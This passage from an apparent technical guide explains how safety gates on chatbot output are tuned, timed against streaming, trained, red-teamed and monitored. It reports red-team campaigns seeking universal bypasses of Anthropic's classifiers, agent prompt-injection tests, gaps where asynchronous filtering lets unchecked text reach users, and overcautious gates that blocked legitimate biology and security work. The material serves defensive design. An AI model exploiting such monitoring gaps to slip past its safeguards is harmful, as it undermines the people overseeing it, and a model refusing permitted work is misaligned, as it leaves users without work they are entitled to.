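These are bare minimums. One unusual response can raise the highest score so much that the gate catches hardly anything. A larger sample lets the builder choose a lower threshold with the same confidence. The responses must also be independent, so ten answers from one conversation count as fewer than ten.

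Gao tested whether thresholds chosen this way worked for probes on AI agents. In one test, Gao used a probe to predict whether an agent would obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. Each test case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and a false alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the whole case. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but at the threshold meant for a 5% false alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Thresholds meant for a 10% rate produced false alarms in 18.7% to 20.0% of cases. In another test, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few to set even a 10% threshold, so the monitor raised no alarms.

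Anthropic's thresholds were off in the other direction. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On production traffic, the system with separate classifiers refused 0.073% and the one with a single guard refused 0.038%. A public dataset like WildChat is therefore good enough for a first setting, but the builder should measure the refusal rate again on live traffic before the gate blocks anything.

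An overall false positive rate can also hide a group of users who get most of the wrong flags. Suppose 1% of the service's responses go to chemistry students, who get 300 of the 410 wrong flags. The rate would be 0.04% overall but 3% for the students. Gao suggests an application may need a limit for each group, though each limit needs its own sample of harmless cases.

Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by giving each kind of mistake a weight and minimizing the weighted total. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. Raising the weight on missed attacks from 1 to 5 cut the share of short attacks their chosen probe missed from 16.7% to 8.6%, but increased the share of short ordinary prompts it wrongly flagged from 0.21% to 0.7%. This approach is helpful when a company can say how bad each mistake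 is but has no fixed limit on false alarms.

### Separate thresholds for harm and factual errors

A gate shouldn't average a score for harm with a score for factual error. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant politely recommends ten times the right dose of ibuprofen. A toxicity classifier scores the answer −5, and a check against the dosing table scores it 3. The average is −1, so a gate with a threshold of 0 would release it. Averaging makes sense for signals that measure the same problem. Scores for different problems need separate thresholds, and the gate should act if any score exceeds its threshold.

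The right threshold depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let *p* be the probability that a response is bad, *M* the cost of releasing a bad response and *F* the cost of flagging a good one. Releasing the response has an expected cost of *pM*, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If releasing instructions for a nerve agent is 999 times as bad as refusing a legitimate question, the gate should block a response when the probability that it contains such instructions reaches 0.1%. If giving a wrong opening time is four times as bad as an unnecessary lookup, the gate should look the time up when the probability that it is wrong reaches 20%. A wrong dose is far worse than a wrong opening time, so the threshold for looking up a dose should be lower, even though an unnecessary lookup is equally bad in both cases.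 The formula only works if the probabilities are well calibrated. If they aren't, the builder should set each threshold using ordinary traffic instead.

*F* differs because the gate handles the two kinds of flag differently. Chegini and colleagues point out that a false alarm about safety blocks a legitimate request, while a false alarm about hallucination makes the system regenerate or correct the answer, which delays the response.

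The base rates differ as well. If 10% of the service's million daily answers contained a factual error, a confidence check with a recall of 44% and a false positive rate of 10% would flag 134,000 of them, compared with 500 flagged for harm. The service may be able to handle that many lookups a day, but not that many refusals.

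## Choosing when to check and what to do with a flagged response

Most chatbots stream their answers, which means they show text while the model is still writing it. A gate can hold text back until it has been checked (buffering), which makes the user wait. It can instead check text that is already on the screen, but then the user may read something harmful before the gate flags it. The better choice depends mainly on how much damage a few harmful sentences could do.

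### Four ways to time the check

Suppose a model writes 60 tokens a second and an answer has 600 tokens, with harmful content from token 301 onwards. A guard that reads finished text needs 0.3 seconds per check, and a guard that scores every token recognizes the harm after ten harmful tokens. Under these made-up assumptions, the four possible timings compare like this:

| Timing | Wait for the first word | Harmful tokens the user sees |
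|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | 10.3 seconds | 0 |
| Hold each chunk of 50 tokens | 1.1 seconds | 0 |
| Score every token as it appears | Almost none | About 10 |
| Release at once and check every 50 tokens in parallel | None | About 68 |

The model spends 10 seconds of the first wait and about 0.8 seconds of the second writing the text. In the last row, the gate can't check tokens 301 to 350 until the model has written all of them, and another 18 tokens appear during the check.

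Holding chunks makes the text appear in bursts, but it delays the last word by only about 0.3 seconds, because the model writes the next chunk while the gate checks the previous one. If a check took longer than the 0.8 seconds the model needs to write a chunk, checks would queue up unless the gate ran several at once.

Checking in chunks looks like the best compromise in the table only because the example's guard recognizes the harm in the first chunk that contains any. Lenin and colleagues point out that an answer beginning "To synthesise this compound, you would first need" could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. If the guard needed one more chunk to tell which, the user would already have 50 tokens of the procedure. Larger chunks give the guard more context but make the user wait longer.

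Checking in chunks also takes more computation, because a guard that judges each chunk in context must reread the earlier text. Over 12 checks of the 600-token answer, the guard reads 3,900 tokens, 6.5 times the answer's length. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* simulated this with 32-token chunks, and the full-response guard became far slower on long answers than a version that scores each new token without rereading the old ones. More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm.

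Holding the whole answer until it has been checked is the obvious choice when nobody is watching the text appear, as with an email draft or an overnight report. It also adds little delay for short answers, since the model writes 60 tokens in a second. An agent's tool call should always wait for its check, because stopping the agent afterwards doesn't restore a deleted file.

### What Microsoft and Amazon offer

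Microsoft and Amazon both let customers choose between holding chunks and checking in parallel. Both hold chunks by default.

| Service and mode | When the user gets text | What the user may see before a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure, default | After the filter has checked it | Only text that passed the filter |
| Microsoft Azure, asynchronous filter | At once | Up to about 1,000 characters of unchecked text |
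| Amazon Bedrock, synchronous (default) | After the filter has checked it | Only text that passed the filter |
| Amazon Bedrock, asynchronous | At once | Whatever appears before the scan finishes |

Microsoft's asynchronous filter returns results for up to about 1,000 characters at a time. This is roughly 250 tokens of English, or four seconds of text at 60 tokens a second, so a short answer could appear in full before the flag arrives. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, customers can also set the filters separately for prompts and answers, and choose how severe content must be in each category before the filter acts.

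Developers sometimes turn off the default mode because it feels slow. In the 2024 forum thread *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk*, a developer whose answers kept stalling switched to the asynchronous filter and reported a dramatic speedup. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for the AI SDK programming toolkit, recommends the same fix for text that arrives slowly and in big chunks. The fix works because the service no longer waits for the filter, so developers who apply it are also deciding that users may see unchecked text.

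AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that in Bedrock's asynchronous mode, inappropriate content may reach the user before the scan is complete and the service blocks the remaining chunks. AWS gives no maximum for how much text can get through first. It says synchronous mode is more accurate because the filter scans every chunk before the user gets it, not because the classifier is better. The mode is a single setting in AWS's *GuardrailStreamConfiguration*, either "sync" or "async", so it is easy to overlook in a code review.

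Bedrock can't mask sensitive information in asynchronous mode. Masking replaces a detail such as a phone number with a placeholder, which is pointless once the user has seen the number. A company that relies on masking therefore has to hold the text until the check finishes.

### How a guard learns where harm begins

Training a guard that scores every token raises the same problem as training a probe, because a harmful answer may have a harmless opening. Developers therefore try to find where the harmful content begins (the onset) and label only the tokens from there on as unsafe.

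People often disagree about which token is the onset, so the Qwen team automated the search. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes the procedure for its token-level guard, Qwen3Guard-Stream:

1. Cut a harmful answer off after each token and have several models continue it from there.
2. Have a full-response guard judge each completed answer, and keep the cuts after which at least 85% of the answers are unsafe or controversial.
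3. Have a large language model read only the text before the cut and decide whether that text is already unsafe.
4. Take the earliest cut that passes both tests as the onset.

The third step is needed because some models will continue an innocent opening in a harmful way. Without this step, the procedure would sometimes put the onset too early.

The training data also needs enough answers that turn harmful partway through. Of the 144,721 unsafe answers in HaloGuard's first training set, only 2.2% had any safe text before the harm. A guard could do well on such data by judging the prompt and ignoring the answer. To test whether HaloGuard did this, Lenin and colleagues gave it 332 pairs of answers. Each pair answered the same prompt, but one answer turned harmful midway and the other stayed safe.

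The guard flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of the pairs, both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe answer, as a guard that classified answers poorly sometimes would, which suggests that it was responding to the prompt. On the harmful answers, its median first alarm came 40 tokens before the onset. A test that measured only whether the guard had stopped the answer in time would have counted those early alarms as successes.

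For the second round of training, the team generated the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, so it knew exactly where the harm began. Just over half of the unsafe answers in this set start with safe text. The team included some that begin with a refusal and then comply, because an earlier version of the guard had missed harmful answers with a refusal added in front.

The guard trained on this second set was better at catching harm that begins midway but worse on standard test sets, so Lenin and colleagues averaged its weights with those of the first guard. In an earlier round of this work, the averaged guard had a recall of 47.6% on the onset test and an average F1 of 81.0 on the standard sets. The second guard alone had a recall of 72.6% and an F1 of 76.3. A builder who compared only F1 scores would pick the guard that is much worse at catching an answer that turns harmful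 halfway. (The onset test came from the same process as the second training set, which favours guards trained on that set.)

### When to stop the answer

As with a probe, the gate needs a rule for turning token scores into a decision. Qwen3Guard-Stream flags an answer only when it labels two tokens in a row unsafe or controversial. HaloGuard has a two-part rule. With *p*ₜ for the probability that the answer is unsafe at token *t*, the gate stops at the first token where

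*p*ₜ ≥ 0.975, or both *p*ₜ₋₁ and *p*ₜ ≥ 0.70

These made-up scores show how it works:

| Scores of successive tokens | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.90, 0.20, 0.10 | The answer continues, because 0.90 is too low to count alone |
| 0.10, 0.75, 0.72 | The gate stops at the third token |
| 0.98 | The gate stops at the first token |

The verdict is final, even if later scores fall. The first part of the rule is for very short answers, such as "Yes" to someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together when they aren't. The second part catches an answer that drifts gradually into harm.

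A rule that needs a long run of high scores can never flag an answer shorter than that run. Lenin and colleagues note that such rules still do well in tests, where most harmful answers are long. HaloGuard's multilingual version has a mild form of this problem, because it stops only after three tokens in a row score at least 0.675. A gate that uses it should hold answers of one or two tokens and check them another way, which takes almost no time.

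### Forecasting harm instead of detecting it

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a guard called StreamGuard to predict whether an answer is going to become harmful. For a cut after token *t*, they had four models write four continuations each. A full-response guard scored each completed answer for harm from 0 to 1, and the training target was the average:

*v*ₜ = (1/16) Σ harmₘ

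Here harmₘ is the score of completed answer *m*. If 12 of the 16 continuations were clearly harmful and four were harmless, the target would be 0.75. The opening "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, so a guard trained to detect where harmful content begins may rate it safe. StreamGuard should give it a high harm score because most continuations would be harmful. An answer that so far contains only "The" gets a low target, even if it later turns harmful.

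A forecast can stop an answer before any harmful text appears, but it can also stop an answer that would have turned out fine. Its accuracy and timing depend on which models wrote the continuations. When Kavumba and colleagues used only Llama-3-8B to write them, the guard raised more of its alarms in time than when they used only Qwen2.5-7B (93.8% against 85.9%), but it wrongly flagged more acceptable answers (5.2% against 4.4%). A company's chatbot model might continue the same openings differently from these models.

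### On time, late or missed

Kavumba and colleagues compared StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream on 813 harmful answers in which people had marked the first unsafe sentence. An alarm counts as on time if it comes by the end of that sentence. The last column gives the false positive rate on XSTest-Response.

| Guard | On time | Late | Missed | Acceptable answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard, 8 billion parameters | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
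| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, 3 billion | 92.4% | 2.8% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4 billion | 91.0% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| StreamGuard, 1 billion | 92.9% | 1.6% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 0.6 billion | 88.3% | 2.1% | 9.6% | 7.1% |

The two largest guards wrongly flag about the same share of acceptable answers, so StreamGuard's lead at that size looks real. The mid-sized pair is harder to judge because StreamGuard misses fewer unacceptable answers but wrongly flags more acceptable ones.

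The share of alarms on time is easy to inflate. All 813 answers are harmful, and in 91% of them the marked sentence is the first one. A guard that raised an alarm at the first token of every answer would score 100%. Kavumba and colleagues found a trade-off between timely alarms and wrong flags when they varied how they trained StreamGuard. When they trained it on the highest of the 16 scores instead of the average, 95.1% of its alarms were on time, but it wrongly flagged 6.8% of acceptable answers. Training on the lowest score reduced the wrong flags to 4.1% and the alarms on time to 82.5%.

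An alarm at the end of the unsafe sentence also counts as on time, although a user watching the text appear would have read the sentence by then. To prevent that, the system has to hold back a short stretch of text, which Lenin and colleagues recommend for the most severe kinds of harm. A 40-token buffer would delay the text by about 0.7 seconds at 60 tokens a second. If the guard reacted within 40 tokens of the start of the harmful text, the user would see none of it.

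*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses a stricter measure on the same answers and finds that the first flagged token falls inside the marked sentence in nearly 86% of cases. Unsafe content is harder to detect in reasoning traces. On 569 examples that included a trace, the guard detected it within the first 128 tokens only about two thirds of the time.

### Whether the guard can keep up with the model

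HaloGuard takes 23.7 milliseconds to process one new token from each of 64 answers on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip. Lenin and colleagues divide that time by 64 and report 0.37 milliseconds per token, but each answer still waits the full 23.7 milliseconds for its score. With only one answer to check, a step takes 22.2 milliseconds.

The difference matters because a model that writes 60 tokens a second produces one every 16.7 milliseconds. HaloGuard would score only about 42 tokens a second per answer, so it would fall further behind as the answer went on. In the 600-token example, it would reach the tenth harmful token after about 7.3 seconds. By then the model would have written about 440 tokens, and the user would have seen about 140 harmful ones instead of ten.

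The gate could probably avoid this by passing the guard two or more tokens at a time, because most of a single-answer step is fixed overhead. Lenin and colleagues also expect a standard software optimization to make these steps much faster. The 0.37 figure is still useful for working out how many chips to buy. One chip can process about 2,700 tokens a second in total, enough for roughly 45 answers at 60 tokens a second each.

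StreamGuard takes between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision, depending on its size. Kavumba and colleagues compared this with two models, one that needs 9.8 milliseconds per token and one that needs 99.2, and every version of the guard kept up with both. With *r* for the guard's time per decision and *g* for the model's time per token, they estimate how many more tokens the user sees after the one that triggers the alarm:

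extra tokens = max(0, ⌈*r* / *g*⌉ − 1)

The brackets mean rounding up. For HaloGuard at 60 tokens a second, *r* / *g* is 1.42, so the formula gives one extra token. The formula leaves out the backlog that builds when a guard is slower than the model, so it is reliable only when *r* is smaller than *g*.

The largest StreamGuard has ten times as many parameters as HaloGuard but takes less than half as long per step on the same kind of chip. The software running a guard can therefore affect its speed more than its size does. These measurements leave out the time it takes to send text to a guard on another machine, so a builder should time the whole path from the model to the screen.

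### When each signal is available

Some signals exist from the first token, while others need a finished answer:

| Signal | Earliest point at which the gate can use it | Sensible timing |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's activations | Every token | While the model writes |
| Token-level guard | Every token, a few milliseconds later | While the model writes, with a short buffer |
| Full-response guard | Once there is a passage to read | Per chunk or on the whole answer |
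| Reader of the reasoning trace | Once the trace is complete | Before the answer appears |
| Average token probability | After a sentence or the whole answer | Before releasing an important claim |
| Repeated sampling | Once several answers exist | After the answer, only where it is needed |
| Follow-up question to the model | Once the answer exists | After the answer, only where it is needed |

Repeated sampling works poorly with streaming. The gate can request ten extra samples along with the answer, but it can't compare them until they are complete, and by then the user has read the streamed answer. The pharmacy's assistant would have to either hold the answer until the comparison finished or correct it afterwards.

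The delay from checking a reasoning trace is less of a problem because the user is already waiting while the model reasons. A second model that takes two seconds to read the trace still lengthens the wait, but the delay is easier to accept after 30 seconds than in a quick chat.

With a cascade, few people notice a delay, because the gate pauses the text only when the probe escalates an answer to the second guard. At Anthropic's escalation rate of 5.5%, about one user in 18 would see a pause. The gate has to pause as soon as the probe escalates, because if it kept showing text while the second guard checks the answer, it would be checking in parallel again.

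### What the gate can do with a flagged answer

Each possible action becomes weaker once the user has seen part of the answer:

| Action | If the user has seen nothing | If part of the answer is on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The user gets no answer | The user is left with a fragment |
| Replace with a safe message | The user never sees the flagged text | The application can delete the text, but the user may have read or copied it |
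| Regenerate | The user waits longer | The user sees the answer change |
| Look up evidence | The gate corrects the claim before release | The application has to add a visible correction |
| Pass to another model | The second model starts afresh | The second model continues the text or starts again |
| Send to a person | The person decides whether to release the answer | The person can only review what happened |

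The loss matters more for some problems than for others. If the pharmacy's assistant gives the wrong closing time, a correction two seconds later fixes nearly all of the damage. A visible correction to a wrong dose might also work, but the parent could have stopped reading by then. Once someone has read instructions for making a nerve agent, a correction doesn't help. A pharmacy could therefore stream its general chat, hold any sentence containing a dose until the gate has checked it against the dosing table, and keep a short buffer so that the gate can catch severe harm.

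Regenerating only the flagged part of a response can be quick. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* tests this with CARE, a system that holds text in a 40-token buffer. When the guard flags something, CARE goes back to before the flagged text and steers the model towards a safer continuation, making up to five attempts. On a test of mostly harmful prompts, the share of safe answers from a small Qwen model rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. The average extra wait was 70 tokens, or 1.2 seconds at 60 tokens a second. With written reasoning switched on, the share of safe answers rose from 43.8% to 72.0%, and the average wait was 101 tokens.

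Ordinary users would wait less, because few of their answers would need a second attempt. But about one answer in seven was still unsafe when the model didn't reason, and more than one in four when it did, so the gate must check each new attempt and have a fallback for when the attempts run out.

Human review takes minutes at best, so in a live chat the application should tell the user that someone is checking the answer. Review before release is more practical for documents and for an agent's proposed actions.

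### Anthropic's refusal signal

When one of Anthropic's streaming classifiers stops a Claude model, the application using the model receives a response with the stop reason "refusal". Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* stresses that this is a successful response, not an error, so a company that monitors only its error rate won't notice it. If the model itself refuses, the refusal arrives as ordinary text without that stop reason. A count of "refusal" stop reasons therefore includes only the classifiers' interventions and understates how often users are refused.

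The response also names the kind of problem, if it fits a named category. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists cyberattacks, biology, the development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, and other harms. The stop can come before the answer begins or in the middle of it. The application then has several things to do:

1. Discard any partial answer.
2. Remove or reword the message that caused the stop, or clear the conversation. Otherwise Claude will keep refusing.
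3. Show the user a clear message, or send the request to another model.
4. Record the stop, so that the company can spot prompts that cause too many of them.

Sending the same request to the same model again usually leads to another refusal, but a different model may be able to answer. Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to its capabilities, so a less capable model may be allowed to answer a request that a stronger one is not. The developer can name up to three fallback models or let Anthropic choose one based on the category. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *Fallback credit* permits Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. Some categories have no recommended fallback. For private reasoning, the developer has to change the prompt.

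What the user sees depends on when the first model is stopped and whether the application streams the answer. If the stop comes before any text, the user waits through both attempts and gets the second model's answer. If it comes partway through a streamed answer, the text stays and the second model continues from it. Without streaming, the API (the connection through which the application uses Claude) leaves out the partial text and the second model starts again. The advice to discard a partial answer therefore seems meant for cases where no other model takes over. A company that doesn't want to keep the first model's unfinished text can request the answer without streaming or hold the streamed text in its own buffer.

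The second model also needs spare capacity. If it is overloaded or the company has reached its usage limit, the API returns the original refusal. A fallback that worked when tested on a quiet day might therefore fail at the busiest times.

### What a wrong stop costs the user

Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate work in cybersecurity, the life sciences and machine learning can trigger its classifiers, so the people whose responses are wrongly stopped will often be professionals.

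The most obvious harm from a wrong flag is delay. If the gate wrongly stops a 600-token answer at token 500, the user has already waited more than eight seconds, and a complete new answer takes another ten. The replacement may also be worse, because it comes from a weaker model. After a fallback, Anthropic's API sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the second model for about an hour. This avoids a predictable refusal on every turn, but if the first flag was wrong, the user loses the stronger model for that time.

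A wrong stop can also cost money. If Anthropic stops a response partway through, it charges for the prompt and the text already streamed. If it stops the response before any text, it charges only when the category is biology, competing AI models or private reasoning, where it measured few false positives as of September 2026. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, but a biologist whose legitimate question is blocked still pays for an empty answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the same charges for conversations that switch models automatically, along with a credit for part of the second attempt.

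Stopping a response mid-answer can create a danger that the full answer didn't have. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant writes "You can give a second dose" and the gate wrongly stops it before "once six hours have passed". That fragment is worse than no answer, so the application should remove it, tell the parent that the answer was incomplete, and give them a pharmacist's phone number.

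## Testing the gate and keeping it accurate

A gate should pass several kinds of test before it blocks anyone's answer, because each kind finds different mistakes. Running the least expensive tests first means that a weak gate fails before the builder has paid experts to attack it:

| Test, in order | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Labelled examples | Recall and false positive rate on typical responses |
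| Acceptable answers on sensitive subjects | Wrong flags that alarming words cause |
| Matched pairs | Whether the gate judges the answer or only the prompt |
| Expert attack testing | How hard it is to get a harmful answer past the gate |
| Shadow deployment | The flag rate on live traffic |

### Building the test examples

The labelled examples should be answers from the service's own model, labelled by people applying the company's written policy. The builder chooses thresholds on one half and keeps the other half for the test. The number of harmful examples limits how precisely the test can measure recall. If the gate catches 90 out of 100 harmful examples, its recall on similar responses could plausibly be from 82% to 95%.

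Some harmful answers are so rare that a tester who asks each question once will probably miss them. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five models with safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions when it answered each one once, always picking the most likely token. When it answered each one 10,000 times with some randomness, 74.0% got at least one harmful answer. A service with a million responses a day will produce some of these rare answers, so its builder should collect many answers to each sensitive prompt when testing.

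Angell and colleagues also found a way to estimate such small probabilities with fewer samples. They add a vector to the model's activations that makes it more willing to comply, collect *k* answers from this altered model, and correct for the change:

estimated probability of harm = (1/*k*) Σ *h*ᵢ × P(answer *i*, original model) / P(answer *i*, altered model)

Here *h*ᵢ is 1 if answer *i* is harmful and 0 if it isn't. A harmful answer that the altered model is 100 times as likely to write as the original counts as a hundredth of an answer. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It needs access to the model's activations, but it gives the builder a supply of harmful answers to test the gate on. Harmless rewording of a question sometimes changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so the test prompts should include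 different wordings.

XSTest-Response is an obvious place to start for acceptable answers on sensitive subjects, but it contains only 368 of them, so HaloGuard's false positive rate of 5.4% has a 95% interval of about 3.5% to 8%. A builder should add a few hundred cases from the service's own field. For example, a pharmacy might include answers to nurses who ask about overdose thresholds.

### Matched pairs and the prompt shortcut

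A matched pair is one prompt with two similarly worded answers, one safe and one unsafe. The gate passes if it flags only the unsafe answer. A gate that used only the prompt would fail every pair, because it would give both answers the same verdict.

After its first round of training, HaloGuard mostly judged the prompt, which Lenin and colleagues call the "prompt shortcut". It passed only 13.9% of its pairs, but would have passed about 32% if its two verdicts in each pair had been independent, given how often it flagged each kind of answer.

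A builder without matched pairs can look for the shortcut by checking when wrong flags occur. In an intermediate version of HaloGuard, 37.4% of wrong flags came within the first three tokens, before the answer had any real content. At the first token, the score was already 0.59 for answers the guard would wrongly flag, compared with 0.24 for those it would not.

Pairs can be misleading if different models wrote the two answers. In an early attempt to correct the guard, Lenin and colleagues trained it on such pairs. It passed 88% of the held-out pairs, but its average F1 on the six standard test sets rose by only 0.16 points. The researchers think the guard had partly learned to recognize each model's writing style, so they then had the same model write both answers in a pair.

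The full correction raised the average F1 from 72.8 to 83.6 and cut wrong flags by 38%, from 1,465 to 912. Recall also rose, from 69.8% to 80.5%. F1 rose most on XSTest-Response and WildGuardTest, where most answers are safe but many prompts sound harmful. On WildGuardTest, the whole gain came from wrong flags falling from 14.1% to 4.9% of acceptable answers, while the share of harmful answers missed rose slightly, from 28.7% to 30.1%. Lenin and colleagues give no matched-pair score for the released guard, so we can't tell from the higher F1 how much of the shortcut remains.

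### How benchmark results mislead

If the alarming prompts in a public test set usually come with harmful answers, a gate can also score well there by judging the prompt instead of the answer. The harm also tends to begin early in the answer, as it did in those Kavumba and colleagues used to test timing, so a high score is weak evidence that the gate will catch answers that turn harmful after a page.

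Labels from other models cause a different problem, because the labelling model's mistakes count as correct. StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream were both trained on labels from full-response Qwen3Guard models. If a tester also used one of those models to label the test answers, a guard that flagged a harmful answer the model had missed would be scored as raising a false alarm.

People should therefore check a random sample of the labels. If they check only the labels that disagree with the gate, they will inflate its score, because corrections can only turn the gate's apparent mistakes into successes, while mistakes that the gate and the labels share will stay hidden.

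Choosing thresholds on the test data also inflates scores. The effect was small for HaloGuard because Lenin and colleagues used one rule for all six test sets. They found that a separate threshold for each set would have raised the average F1 by about three points. A live gate can't use separate thresholds this way because live requests aren't labeled with the test set they resemble.

### Attack testing and how much the counts prove

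Unlike stored examples, attackers adapt to the gate, so Anthropic offered outside red-teamers maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign, for getting past four successive systems. Each campaign had eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A failure counted as serious if a single approach got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

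Cunningham and colleagues report the number of failures and attempts, from which the last two columns follow:

| System | Serious failures | Attempts | Failures per million attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| One guard reading prompt and response together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Cascade of two guards | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
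| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The intervals assume that failures are independent and occur at a constant rate, so their number follows a Poisson distribution. If the rate were at the upper limit, there would be only a 2.5% chance of a count as low as the one observed, and the same chance of a count as high if the rate were at the lower limit.

All four intervals include a rate of 15 per million, so the evidence for the ranking is much weaker than the point estimates suggest. Even the gap between the oldest and newest systems could be due to chance. If they were equally strong, the newest would have at most one of their 14 combined failures about 15% of the time.

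There is somewhat better evidence that reading the prompt and response together helps, as all three later systems do. Those systems had eight failures in 993,000 attempts combined. If they were no stronger than the oldest system, there would be only a 4% to 5% chance of their having eight or fewer of the 21 failures.

The real uncertainty is larger than these calculations imply. One person may send thousands of variations on the same idea, so the attempts aren't independent. The campaigns also differed in which Claude models the systems protected, and for the last two, Anthropic replaced half of the questions, changed the rewards and gave red-teamers sample questions with the grading criteria.

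The number of failures also depends on who attacks. None of the five failures against the cascade of two guards produced fully detailed answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the reward programme later found universal attacks, using automated tools and a lot of effort. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, more than 1,000 hours of paid attacks had produced no universal attack, but the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

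A smaller company may see no failures even if its gate sometimes fails. If *n* independent attempts to get past the gate all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A thousand failed attempts therefore rule out only success rates above about 0.3%.

Attack testing should continue after launch. HaloGuard's developers run a weekly cycle of four days of attacks, then three days of retraining. They attribute each successful attack to the guard that should have stopped it, the one that reads prompts or the one that reads responses. If the response guard was at fault, they add a matched safe answer to the training data so that the guard doesn't simply learn to avoid the prompt. For attacks on agents, they plant secret text in the agent's environment and count a success only if that exact text leaks, so the result doesn't depend on another model's judgement.

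### Shadow deployment

In a shadow deployment, the gate scores live responses and records what it would have done, but doesn't act. Cunningham and colleagues ran their newest system this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The system's 0.05% flag rate comes from that run.

Running the gate on live traffic without blocking any responses is the best way to measure the flag rate, because no test set contains the same mix of requests as the service. It also shows whether the gate can keep up during busy periods. Reviewers can read the flagged responses and correct the threshold before the gate starts blocking answers. A few weeks of testing is better than a day, since traffic on a Monday morning during exam season may be very different from traffic on a Sunday.

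A shadow deployment can't measure recall, because nobody knows how many harmful responses the gate failed to flag. It also can't show how people react to being blocked. Ordinary users may rephrase a question or give up when blocked, and attackers have no reason to adapt to a gate that never stops them. The new gate gives no protection during the trial, so any existing gate has to stay on.

### Gates that blocked legitimate work

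Anthropic deliberately set a strict gate when it launched Claude Fable 5. Classifiers sent most requests related to biology or chemistry, and many about cybersecurity, to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said at the time that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

The average hid large differences between users. Silicon Canals describes tests in which the question "What are mitochondria" went to the weaker model. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling reported that new coding sessions were flagged on essentially the first turn. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, quotes an IBM security researcher who said the model rejected even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post.

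Many of the biology flags came from the policy, not from classifier errors. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch because misuse could have been catastrophic and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A more accurate classifier with the same policy would still have flagged the question about mitochondria.

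Anthropic therefore rewrote the rules to allow more harmless uses, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier on new data. In its tests, these changes cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a switch, so the model remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

A gate may flag fewer responses because it has become more accurate, because its policy is looser, or because it misses more harmful cases. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the company's newest cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer false positives, partly because the policy now lets the model look for software vulnerabilities. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the change as roughly 60% fewer interventions per session for some users, which is a different measure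 because some interventions are correct. A builder who loosens a policy should rerun the known harmful examples, as Anthropic did when it checked that its new biology classifier still generally triggered on dangerous research.

### What to monitor after launch

The most basic check is whether the gate is running. If it stops, no user gets a wrong flag, so nobody complains. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not cover 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Cunningham and colleagues warn that infrastructure bugs can let harmful content through as effectively as a deliberate attack. A builder should count the responses that reach users without a score, and regularly send a known harmful example through the live system to confirm that the gate flags it.

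The flag rate is easy to track, but it varies by chance. With an average of 500 flags a day, the count would fall between about 430 and 570 on nearly every day from random variation alone. A count of 700 would therefore need an explanation, such as an attack, a news event or a software update. Reviewers have to read some of the flagged responses to find the cause, since the count doesn't show whether the extra flags are correct.

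Appeals help find wrong flags but greatly undercount them. Suppose 410 of the 500 flags are wrong, 40 users appeal, and reviewers agree with 30 of them. Reviewers would find only 30 of the 410 mistakes through appeals, while a random sample of 100 flags would probably contain about 82. Appeals also provide no information about harmful responses that the gate released.

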